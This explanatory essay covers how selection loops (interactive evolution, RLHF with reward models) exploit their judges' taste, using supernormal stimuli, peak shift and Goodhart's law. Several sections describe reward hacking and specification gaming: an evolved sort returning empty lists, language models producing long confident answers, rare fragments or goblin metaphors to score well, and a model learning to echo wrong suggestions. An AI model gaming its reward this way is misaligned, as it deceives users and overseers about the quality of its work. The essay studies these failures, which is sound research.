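# How search guided by human interest comes to exploit human attention and taste

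## What does it mean for a search to exploit its human judges?

Interactive evolution searches for pictures, tunes or designs using a person's choices in place of the formula that an evolutionary algorithm normally uses to score its candidates. In one round, a screen shows 15 small pictures, most of them smears, stripes and gradients, and the person clicks the one or few that look most interesting. The program copies the clicked pictures, makes small random changes to the copies, blends features from different pictures if the person clicked more than one, and shows the next 15 for the person to choose from. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes this procedure for a public website of the same name.

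Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. The random changes act on this network rather than on pixels, so altering one number can bend or recolour a shape across the whole image. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the system in which AI models pick the pictures. In that version, exact copies of the parents stay on the next screen, so little is lost when a pick produces nothing worth pursuing.

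This process is an example of a selection loop, a repeated cycle in which a generator makes variants, a judge picks some, and the picks shape the next variants. The judge can be one person, a crowd whose clicks a website counts, or a model trained to predict what people would choose. In every case, the generator receives only the judge's preference among the variants shown, without the reason for it. Someone who clicks because a composition is good sends the same signal as someone who clicks because a red spot caught their eye.

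### Why use people at all

People easily recognise what interests them, but find it hard to write down the rule they follow. At 500 by 400 pixels and 24 bits of colour, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{1{,}444{,}943}$ possible images, a count that Secretan and colleagues take from the computer artist Jon McCormack. Nearly all of them are visual noise, and people pick out the rare exceptions at a glance. Experience with hand-written scores for interest has been discouraging.

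*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which an evolutionary search satisfied the scoring formula without doing what the researchers intended. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored each body by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over, because a long fall is fast. In another case, researchers wanted a program that sorted numbers, and tested whether its output was in order. The search produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

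Formulas for novelty have the same trouble. Novelty search, an algorithm that rewards a candidate for being unlike earlier ones, scores a candidate $x$ by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, and the result depends heavily on how distance is defined. If the distance compares pictures pixel by pixel, two screens of random static lie far apart, and the search can keep collecting static forever. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which proposes using language models to judge what people would find interesting, makes the more general point that a learning program can score well on a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ on the surface. Woolley and Stanley (2012), who are sympathetic to novelty search, acknowledge in *Exploring Promising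 Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that it gets lost in very large spaces.

Their remedy was to put a person back in the search. A person can follow hunches about what looks promising without having to state them, and can change criteria when something unexpected turns up. The writer of a formula has to know in advance which intermediate steps deserve a reward, and those steps often look nothing like the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives much the same reason for training simulated robots on human choices: in some tasks, people can recognise the behaviour they want but can neither demonstrate nor specify it. The need for a judge has grown since. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) observes that AI agents in mathematics now produce conjectures and lemmas faster than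 anyone can read them, so the bottleneck becomes choosing among them.

A search that replaces the formula with a person still has a score, which is now the person's response. Sims could read his formula and work out afterwards why falling over scored so well, but nobody can list everything that makes a particular person click.

### Open-ended search depends on its observer

Many selection loops aim at open-ended search, meaning a search with no fixed target whose purpose is to keep producing things that are new and worth having. "New" and "worth having" are both vague, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to make them exact by bringing in an observer. A system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ one after another. The observer, having seen the first $t$ of them, predicts some later artifact $X_T$, and the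 loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The system is *novel* if, wherever the observer stops learning, there is always a less predictable artifact further on:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

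A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. This definition excludes static. A television showing random noise is learnable, since the observer gradually works out the statistics of the noise, but after that nothing on the screen is novel. A television that jumps at random between unrelated kinds of noise may keep surprising the observer, but it is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

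Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. To a mouse, the designs may be novel but are never learnable. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, while an alien with vast knowledge of the field can follow every design but may find none of them new. What counts as interesting also depends on the observer, because the definition has no separate term for interest and relies on whatever the observer's loss function covers. So if an observer attends only to colour and contrast, a stream of ever stranger colour effects could qualify as open-ended for that observer.

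The observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition can only watch and predict, unlike the judge in a selection loop. The judge's picks determine what comes next, so over many rounds the sequence adapts to the judge. The definition does not address this adaptation, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Appeal, substance and exploitation

An artifact's *appeal* is how strongly a judge immediately responds to it. Its *substance* is what the same judge would still value in it after more time, information or use. Both terms refer to the judge's own responses, so neither requires an outside standard of good art or writing. A wallpaper pattern that someone likes at a glance and still likes after a year on the wall has substance for that person, however simple it is.

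*Exploitation of the judge* is a rise in appeal, produced by selection, that substance does not match. Suppose a judge rates artifacts from 1 to 10 at first sight, and rates them again after living with them for a month. Write $a_t$ for the average first rating of the artifacts from round $t$ and $s_t$ for the average later one. Exploitation over $t$ rounds is then the gap

$$(a_t - a_0) - (s_t - s_0)$$

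when $a_t$ has risen and the gap is positive. If first ratings climb from 4 to 8 while later ratings climb from 4 to 5, the gap is 3. The artifacts have nonetheless improved by the judge's own lights, which is easy to lose sight of: exploitation and real progress can happen in the same run. It is a worse case when later ratings stay flat or fall.

Exploitation must also be "produced by selection", meaning that the loop keeps favouring whatever the judge responds to, and the response and the later value diverge. If a judge gives higher first ratings in round 30 because of a generous mood, that is measurement error. A single gaudy picture in round 1 is not exploitation either, because repeated selection did not produce it.

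"Exploit" does not imply intent here. Mutation is undirected, and the program in the opening example has no representation of the person. Engineers use the word the same way when they say that a search exploits a bug in a physics simulator.

### Three things a loop can arrive at

High appeal without matching substance comes in several forms, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

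A **supernormal stimulus** is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object the judge evolved or learned to respond to. In the standard example, from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, an oystercatcher offered a giant model egg next to its own will try to brood the model. A stimulus is supernormal only in comparison with a natural object, here the bird's own egg, so an object with no natural counterpart does not qualify even if it draws a strong response.

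An **eye-catching but shallow artifact** appeals to judges at first but offers them little afterwards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes long, confident-sounding answers from language models that score well but help the reader no more than plainer ones would. We can see the problem by comparing the judge's first opinion with their opinion after trying to use the answer, without needing a natural counterpart for comparison.

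An output **tuned to one set of judges' quirks** appeals to those judges for reasons that other people do not share, so the relevant comparison is with a different group of judges. Language models use certain words much more often than human writers do, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this at least partly to the people who compared the models' answers during training and favoured texts containing such words. It is unclear whether that taste came from who the raters were or from the rating task itself. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) cautions that raters may treat "delve", the most notorious of these words, differently from the rest.

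Gangloff's account of mathematical taste offers a compact way to write the last distinction down. Each evaluator $c$ values a result according to a weighted sum of its features, and the weights split into two parts,

$$w_c = w_0 + \delta_c,$$

where $w_0$ is the average over a group of evaluators and $\delta_c$ is the individual's deviation from it. A loop that serves a single judge can raise appeal by following either part. Artifacts that follow $w_0$ will tend to please the rest of the group, and artifacts that follow $\delta_c$ may leave the others cold. But a large $w_0$ is no guarantee of substance. Gangloff is careful to say that agreement within one culture may only reflect what its members have learned to value together, and a whole species can share a weakness for giant eggs.

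The categories can overlap. A cartoon face with enormous eyes might be a supernormal stimulus and also bore everyone within a minute.

### When the judge is a model of a person

People tire, so a session of interactive evolution typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge only a small part of it. They showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. They then trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts which output people will prefer, on those answers and used its predictions as the reward.

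The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it assumes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score the reward model gives. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of 1 point means about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Only differences in score have any meaning, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out: adding 100 to every answer's score would change no prediction. The chess rating system works on the same principle, with players in place of answers.

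Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this score to work on language models. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its answers, and fit a reward model to them. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, over and over. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a distribution over answers) that achieves

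$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues explain that developers want this penalty because without it, the policy may move into regions where the reward model is wrong and score highly there without improving. This training is a selection loop with the language model as the generator and the reward model as the judge, and it runs for far more rounds than any person would sit through.

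A loop that uses a reward model can also exploit the model's errors, which cannot happen with the 15-picture screen. If raters really do choose the long, confident answer over a plainer and equally useful one, a reward model that gives it a high score has predicted them correctly, and the loop is exploiting people through an accurate copy of their taste. In another of Lambert's examples, a model repeats rare fragments of text because some accident of the reward model's training gives them high scores. It is hard to imagine a rater choosing that output, so in this case the loop is exploiting an error in the copy.

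*Reward hacking* is the usual name for scoring higher on the training signal without getting better at what the signal was supposed to measure. The term covers both cases, but asking raters of the original kind to choose again would often show which one has occurred, at least for gross failures. Sometimes the signal is faulty from the start. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how a reward meant to flag good answers in a "Nerdy" style happened to favour creature metaphors, and ChatGPT's answers filled up with goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed that reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but a flaw in human taste can't be repaired that way.

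These failures are examples of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's. The economist Charles Goodhart, after whom the law is named, wrote about statistical regularities collapsing once someone uses them for control. The law can apply to RLHF in two places, because the reward model's score stands in for a rater's choice, and that choice, made in seconds, stands in for what the rater would value on reflection. Collecting more comparisons should make the score a better predictor of raters' choices, but if the raters are just as hurried as before, it will do little to bring those choices closer to what they would value on reflection.

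## Why can an artificial object attract more strongly than anything real?

The oystercatcher is one of many birds that try to brood a giant model egg. In the mid-twentieth century, Niko Tinbergen and his students offered nesting birds plaster eggs of various sizes, colours and markings, and watched which ones they sat on. Most preferred eggs that were bigger than their own, with stronger colours and bolder markings. Some small songbirds, which lay pale blue eggs dappled with grey, chose a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, so large that they kept sliding off it. Ross-Smith's doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), lists similar results for herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

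A bird that follows a rule like "the bigger and bluer, the better" makes few mistakes in the wild, because real eggs don't get large enough for the rule to fail. The plaster dummies are outside the range of eggs for which the rule evolved.

### Tinbergen's gull chicks

Tinbergen's best-known evidence comes from herring gulls. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1947, Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads, varied the colour and position of the patch, and counted the pecks. In 1950, he and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip than at an accurate model of the parent's head.

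In the original data from the patch experiment, chicks pecked most at a black patch, which is not the result textbooks usually give. Tinbergen left his data sheets behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and the biologist Carel ten Cate later compared them with the published accounts, according to a blog post by his former student Machteld (2013). Tinbergen had shown the red-patched head more often than any other, decided that this had spoiled the comparison, and adjusted the figures. He later described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every head appeared equally often. A *Nature* report, reposted by Talpa in *The red spot*, compares the study to an anecdote that grew with each retelling.

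ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the original heads. Red did not win when chicks saw it more often than the other colours, and it did win when they saw all the heads equally often. So Tinbergen's guess about the error was right, although that hardly excuses reporting an experiment that he never did. The replication also showed that the chicks' interest in the red-patched head fell disproportionately with the extra showings. Even an inborn preference wears down with repetition, and a count of responses depends on what the animal has seen in the last few minutes.

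Those experiments concerned the natural red patch. Ross-Smith retested the striped rod on chicks of the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative, with mixed results:

| Experiment | Chicks | Pecks in 30 s at the rod | Pecks in 30 s at the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod against side and underside views of the head | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Rod features added to the head one at a time | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
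| Rod features removed one at a time | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 |

The rod's lead ranges from twofold to a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ross-Smith suggests that in the third experiment most of the models had enough of the rod's features to make the chicks peck at close to their maximum rate. But the ordinary head had none of those features, and it also drew almost twice as many pecks as in the second experiment. The supernormal effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend a lot on the particular chicks and the session.

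The second experiment also shows which features make the rod attractive. Adding three white stripes to the ordinary head raised the count from 10.4 pecks to 17.1. Making the bill red raised it to 13.9, a gain that was not statistically significant, and making the bill longer or thinner had almost no effect. The separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5. If features add up in this way, a search can collect them one by one without having to find the full combination by luck.

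Large gulls have no white stripes on their bills, so the rod's white stripes, its most effective feature, don't exaggerate anything on the parent. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the bill seen from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith made a model of that view, and chicks pecked at it no more than at the side view. Her own evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the rod resembles food. Worms, insect larvae and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed, and chicks chose food items with some of these properties. She also cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller in which chicks peeped at model heads but stayed nearly silent in front of rods, while still pecking at them vigorously. Perhaps chicks peck at the rod because it looks like a worm rather than a parent, but peck counts alone can't show this.

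The preference also has limits. Ross-Smith tried rods from 1 to 12 mm thick. The number of pecks peaked at about 18.6 for the 3 and 4.5 mm rods, then fell to 15.7 for the thickest.

### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggeration. An animal rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one often responds most to a third, which differs from the unrewarded stimulus in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this *peak shift*.

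The simplest case has only one training stimulus. In 1956, Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a patch of yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and then tested them on other wavelengths. The birds pecked most at the rewarded colour and also pecked at similar ones, but less as the colour became more different, as shown in the curve that Tufts University reproduces in its teaching material.

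Hanson added a second light in 1959. His pigeons still got food for pecking at 550 nm, but they also saw a light that never brought food, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm depending on the group. Pigeons without this extra training pecked most at 550 nm. Those trained with the unrewarded lights closest to 550 nm pecked most at around 540 nm, a colour that had never brought them food. The shift was smaller when the unrewarded light was further from 550 nm.

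Kenneth Spence had already proposed an explanation, in which reward builds up a tendency to respond around one stimulus, non-reward builds up a tendency to hold back around the other, and the animal acts on the difference. To see how this moves the peak, take two bell curves of equal width, with heights invented for illustration:

$$N(\lambda) = 100\,e^{-(\lambda-550)^2/450} \;-\; 80\,e^{-(\lambda-560)^2/450}$$

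| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| 540 | 80 | 33 | 47 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Moving from 550 to 540 nm lowers the tendency to respond by 20 points and the tendency to hold back by 31, so the difference between them grows. By 530 nm, the tendency to hold back has little left to lose, and the tendency to respond has dropped a long way. The difference is largest at about 542 nm. If the unrewarded light were at 590 nm instead, the two curves would barely overlap and the peak would move by less than 1 nm.

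In this example, the response is about a third higher at the peak than at the rewarded light. Weiss and Weissman (1992) measured a similar effect in birds that had come to peck at a coloured key because food followed it. The birds pecked 33% to 80% faster at the displaced colour than at the colours they had trained on (abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*).

Spence's account predicts roughly where the peak falls but often underestimates its height. Subtraction can only lower the response, so the account predicts that a bird with discrimination training will peck less at its favourite colour than a bird without such training. Trained birds often peck more, an effect known as behavioural contrast.

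Another explanation treats the shift as sensible behaviour under uncertainty. A light that looks like 550 nm might actually be 560 nm, while a light that looks like 540 nm is less likely to be. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones offer a Bayesian model, which weighs probabilities, for the peak shift they observed in poultry chicks.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how animals respond to new stimuli and found much the same patterns in groups as distant as insects, fish and birds. According to the review, peak shift and the supernormal effect do not differ in principle. In peak shift, the animal learns during its life which stimuli to avoid, while in the supernormal effect the avoidance has evolved. This would mean that if most things a bird should not brood are smaller and duller than an egg, the bird would most prefer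 an egg larger and brighter than any it will lay.

### Hidden preferences

Peak shift explains why a bird might like a larger egg, but it does not explain white stripes. In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak made a more general argument, which Ross-Smith summarises. Any system for recognising things, whether a brain or an artificial network, develops from a limited set of examples. Selection or learning corrects only its responses to those examples. Some of its responses to other things will be stronger than any response to a familiar object, and they stay hidden until a suitable stimulus appears.

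The simplest possible recogniser makes the point. Suppose it describes a stimulus by a list of features $x$ and responds with strength $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum. Let $v$ be a feature that no example has ever had, such as stripes on a bill. Adding an amount $c$ of it to a familiar stimulus changes the response to

$$w \cdot (x + c\,v) = w \cdot x + c\,(w \cdot v)$$

The examples did not constrain $w \cdot v$, because $v$ never appeared in them, so it is unlikely to be exactly zero. If it is positive, the stimulus becomes more attractive as more of the feature is added. Real nervous systems are not linear, so their response eventually stops rising, as it did with Ross-Smith's thicker rods. Ghirlanda and Enquist start from a similar model in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, representing each stimulus as a pattern of activity in the animal's sensory receptors.

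Signals can evolve to exploit such a preference. A male that happens to have the attractive feature gets more mates, his sons inherit it, and females then choose among males that vary in how much of it they have. In this selection loop, females choose among the variants that inheritance produces. When Enquist and Arak simulated the loop with simple neural networks, the signals became exaggerated even though the exaggeration served no purpose for the receiver.

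Ross-Smith collects cases in which animals prefer a signal that their own species lacks. Females of the South American frog *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer calls that end with an extra sound, which males of a related species make but their own males do not. Female least auklets, a small seabird, prefer males with crests, though least auklet males have none. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, tested chicks using Tinbergen's method of counting pecks at cardboard heads. Adult laughing gulls have no red spot on the bill, yet Ross-Smith reports that in Hailman's 1962 work the chicks aimed pecks at the spot on a model of another gull species.

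These preferences may not be accidents of how the nervous system is wired. An ancestor may have had the trait and lost it, or the preference may come from another part of the animal's life. The frog evidence weighs somewhat against the first explanation, because most of the related species also lack the extra sound. As a cause of evolution, a hidden preference differs from peak shift because it can favour an entirely new trait, while peak shift can only exaggerate an existing one. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, propose that peak shift can drive signals to change, but they describe the bias as directional and limited.

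### Sensory traps

According to the *sensory trap hypothesis*, some males attract females by imitating something that females already respond to for a reason unrelated to mating, often to find food or shelter. For example, males of the water mite *Neumania papillator* tremble their legs near a hunting female, who mistakes the vibrations for prey and approaches.

A female sometimes loses by responding to a sensory trap, but she can also lose by ignoring it, since a mite that stops responding to trembling water will miss real meals. Responding can even benefit the female. In some fiddler crabs, males build small hoods of sand beside their burrows, and females run to them because crabs run to any upright object when they might be in danger. The females are safer on the way and find mates more easily. In Iberian rock lizards, the male's scent contains a substance also found in the lizards' prey.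 Only well-fed males can spare much of it, so a female attracted to the smell of food ends up with a healthier mate.

Receivers can also learn, or evolve, to tell the imitation from the original. Males of some Mexican fish in the family Goodeidae have a yellow band on the tail that looks like a damselfly larva. In species with the most conspicuous bands, females try to eat the band less often but are as attracted as ever to males that have it. Female sea lampreys make a similar distinction by smell. They use the odour of larvae to find spawning grounds. That odour shares a compound with the scent of males, but females use a second compound to tell the two apart.

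So a signal that began by exploiting a response can end up informing the receiver. Whether an attraction is exploitative depends on how the receiver fares later, not on what the attraction was originally for, and the female crabs fare well. But such adjustment takes many generations, or at least repeated experience with consequences, and a judge who picks a picture and moves on may have neither.

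### Images optimised against neurons and brain models

Tinbergen had to think of his dummies himself, but in 2019 several groups of neuroscientists used an algorithm to create the stimuli. Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys while the animals looked at computer-generated images. They used interactive evolution, but selected images by a neuron's firing instead of a person's clicks, and made random changes to the codes from which a generative network produced the images. Some of the evolved images resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others matched no recognisable category. Many made the neuron fire more than the natural photographs the team used for comparison.

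Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used another method in the same year. They built a model of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, used it to optimise images, and then showed the images to the monkey to measure how its actual neurons responded. Edgar Walker and colleagues did the same with mice.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) left out that last step. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts the activity an fMRI scanner would record across the human cortex. Bladon and Bent sought images that would produce high predicted activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, and low predicted activity elsewhere. They started with an image described by its spatial frequencies, calculated how each small change would affect the predicted activity, adjusted the image accordingly, and repeated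 this 3,000 times. The resulting images contain eyes, nose ridges and jaw lines in strange arrangements.

On a scale where zero is average activity, the model predicted 0.339 for the optimised image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of one, and slightly below zero for random noise. The optimised image scored about a quarter of a standard deviation above the photograph. That is about four times the photograph's score, but a ratio means little on a scale whose zero is an average, and the comparison uses only one photograph. More importantly, 0.339 is a model's prediction. Bladon and Bent did not show the image to anyone in a scanner or ask anyone whether they liked it. They also found that the highest-scoring image was not always the one that looked most like a face. When they allowed colour, the score stayed about the same, but the optimisation covered the face with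 a fine pink and teal texture, which they attribute to quirks of the vision network that TRIBE v2 relies on.

Artificial images had a more modest effect in a test that measured brain responses. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) optimised images to raise predicted activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and then scanned six new people while they viewed the images. Most of the optimised images showed faces with strong expressions, such as wide smiles and bared teeth. They raised amygdala activity clearly above the level for neutral photographs, but did no better than the 65 ordinary photographs that the model had ranked highest out of 72,000 ($p = 0.87$).

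This result is only weak evidence that human superstimuli for the amygdala don't exist. Chen and colleagues used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures, stopped the optimisation early to keep the images varied, and used an average model instead of one fitted to each viewer. Each choice probably made an extreme stimulus less likely. Still, the result is a good reason to wait for brain scans when a model predicts that an optimised image will produce a stronger response than any photograph.

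### How much carries over to human taste

Peak shift also occurs in people. Livesey and McLaren (2009) taught participants to sort two very similar colours into two categories, then tested them on a wider range. At first their responses peaked at a displaced colour, as those of Hanson's pigeons did. During the test the peak disappeared, and responses grew stronger the further the colour moved in one direction. Livesey and McLaren attribute the change to participants finding a rule they could put into words. This makes human judges harder to predict than pigeons. If anything, having a rule removed the limit on how extreme a colour could be and still get a strong response. However, the participants were sorting colours, which is very different from enjoying them.

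Art may work this way too. In *Sensory Optimization*, Evans (2019) argues that artists optimise physical objects for their effects on the human system for recognising things. The evidence comes from neural networks trained to label photographs, with almost no art among their training images. When researchers adjust a picture to activate such a network as strongly as possible, they get caricatures, hybrid creatures and abstract patterns, much as human artists do. In one example, a plate of meatballs turned into a mass of dogs' heads because the network had trained on 120 breeds of dog. Artists can't compute gradients as the researchers do, but they can experiment and learn from each other. Evans gives the example of medieval painters, who made small changes to earlier Madonnas, so the search continued from one artist to the next.

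This is a good argument that people could have invented pictures using ordinary vision and general intelligence, without a special instinct for art, but it is weaker on why people enjoy art. Evans concedes that neuroscience cannot fully explain why stimulation by these visual features should give pleasure, and that this kind of optimisation does not easily explain art that conveys ideas or an experience of war. Studies of actual artworks help only a little. Costa and Corazza compared 776 painted portraits with photographs of people matched for age and sex, and found that painters enlarged and rounded the eyes and lips. The comparison shows what painters do, and perhaps what their patrons paid for, but not how long the effect of large eyes lasts on someone who lives with the painting.

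If Evans is even partly right, a picture can be a superstimulus without being shallow. A good caricature, for example, exaggerates its subject, but someone may keep it on their wall for decades.

Popular writing goes much further than this evidence. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett popularized the idea in a 2010 book, and The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* lists obesity, addiction to television and video games, and the wars of the twentieth century among the problems that such stimuli drive. Some writers also use superstimuli to argue that people's choices do not reveal what they value. The case for food is fairly plausible, since sugar and fat were scarce for most of human history and manufactured foods can be compared with natural ones. But the price, availability and advertising of food changed at the same time, and an evolutionary story about cravings can't separate their effects.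 For wars, it is hard even to identify the natural object that the exaggerated one is supposed to outdo.

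## Why does repeated selection raise appeal faster than substance?

An oystercatcher encounters a giant egg only if an ethologist makes one, but a selection loop makes new variants every round. If the loop's judge has a weakness, some variant will probably exploit it eventually. Simple mathematics shows how much repeated selection then raises appeal and how much it raises substance. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

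### One choice

Suppose a judge looks at 15 pictures and keeps the best one. Each picture has some substance $S$ and some appeal $E$, and both follow a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1). The judge is fairly thoughtful, so the pick depends on substance as well as on the immediate response, through the score

$$J = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,E$$

If substance and appeal are independent, $J$ also has a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of 15 scores averages about 1.74. The winner's average substance is then $0.6 \times 1.74 = 1.04$ and its average appeal is $0.8 \times 1.74 = 1.39$. Both have risen, and the exploitation gap is only 0.35.

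The result changes if eye-catching pictures tend to be the ones that people value less later. With a correlation $\rho$ between substance and appeal, the winner's averages are

$$\bar S = 1.74\,\frac{0.6 + 0.8\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 0.96\rho}}, \qquad \bar E = 1.74\,\frac{0.8 + 0.6\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 0.96\rho}}$$

| Correlation | Winner's substance | Winner's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
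| −0.5 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 1.15 |
| −0.8 | −0.14 | 1.15 |

At a correlation of −0.8, the judge would do better on substance by picking at random, even though the score gives substance a positive weight. Selection lowers substance on average when $0.6 + 0.8\rho$ is negative, which happens when $\rho$ is below −0.75. For general weights $w_S$ and $w_E$, the threshold is $-w_S/w_E$. A correlation can't go below −1, so a judge who gives substance at least as much weight as appeal avoids this reversal, as long as the two vary equally.

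Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general version. They split a score into the goal $G$ and an error $\xi$, both on bell curves, and keep everything that scores above a high cutoff $m$. The average goal among the survivors is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}\; m$$

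With $G = 0.6S$ and $\xi = 0.8E$, the numerator changes sign at the same correlation of −0.75. If the goal varies more than the error, the numerator is always positive, and harder selection keeps improving the goal. Even then, the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the survivors, because its correlation with the goal shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

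Picking itself produces a strong negative correlation between substance and appeal among the winners, because a picture with little of one can win only if it has a lot of the other. If substance and appeal start out independent, and many judges each pick from their own 15 pictures, the correlation between the two among the winners is about −0.5. Random changes in the next round weaken this correlation but do not necessarily remove it.

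### Many rounds

Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a round of picking changes an artifact's share of the population, so that $\omega = 2$ means twice as common. Shares always add up to one, so the average of $\omega$ is 1, and the average of any trait $T$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar T = \mathbb{E}[\omega T] - \mathbb{E}[T] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, T)$$

This is the selection part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. It applies to every trait, including those the judge never considers. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

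In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for language models and test it. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion attributed to another person, and the suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. When they were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every suggestion, including wrong ones. Although agreement itself was not rewarded, it often coincided with being right. The model did not learn to follow the suggestions when they were right 10% of the time, or 25%, which is no better than guessing among the four options.

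In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model during training on mathematical word problems. The changes the equation predicted had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. A high correlation is to be expected, because the equation is an identity and has to hold apart from sampling error. The equation explains a change after the fact but can't forecast the next one unless the covariances are known.

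For substance and appeal together, suppose that an artifact's share grows in proportion to how far it exceeds the average on each trait:

$$\omega = 1 + \beta_S (S - \bar S) + \beta_E (E - \bar E)$$

Putting this into the covariance gives the two-trait selection equation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta \bar S \\ \Delta \bar E \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} V_S & C \\ C & V_E \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \beta_S \\ \beta_E \end{pmatrix}$$

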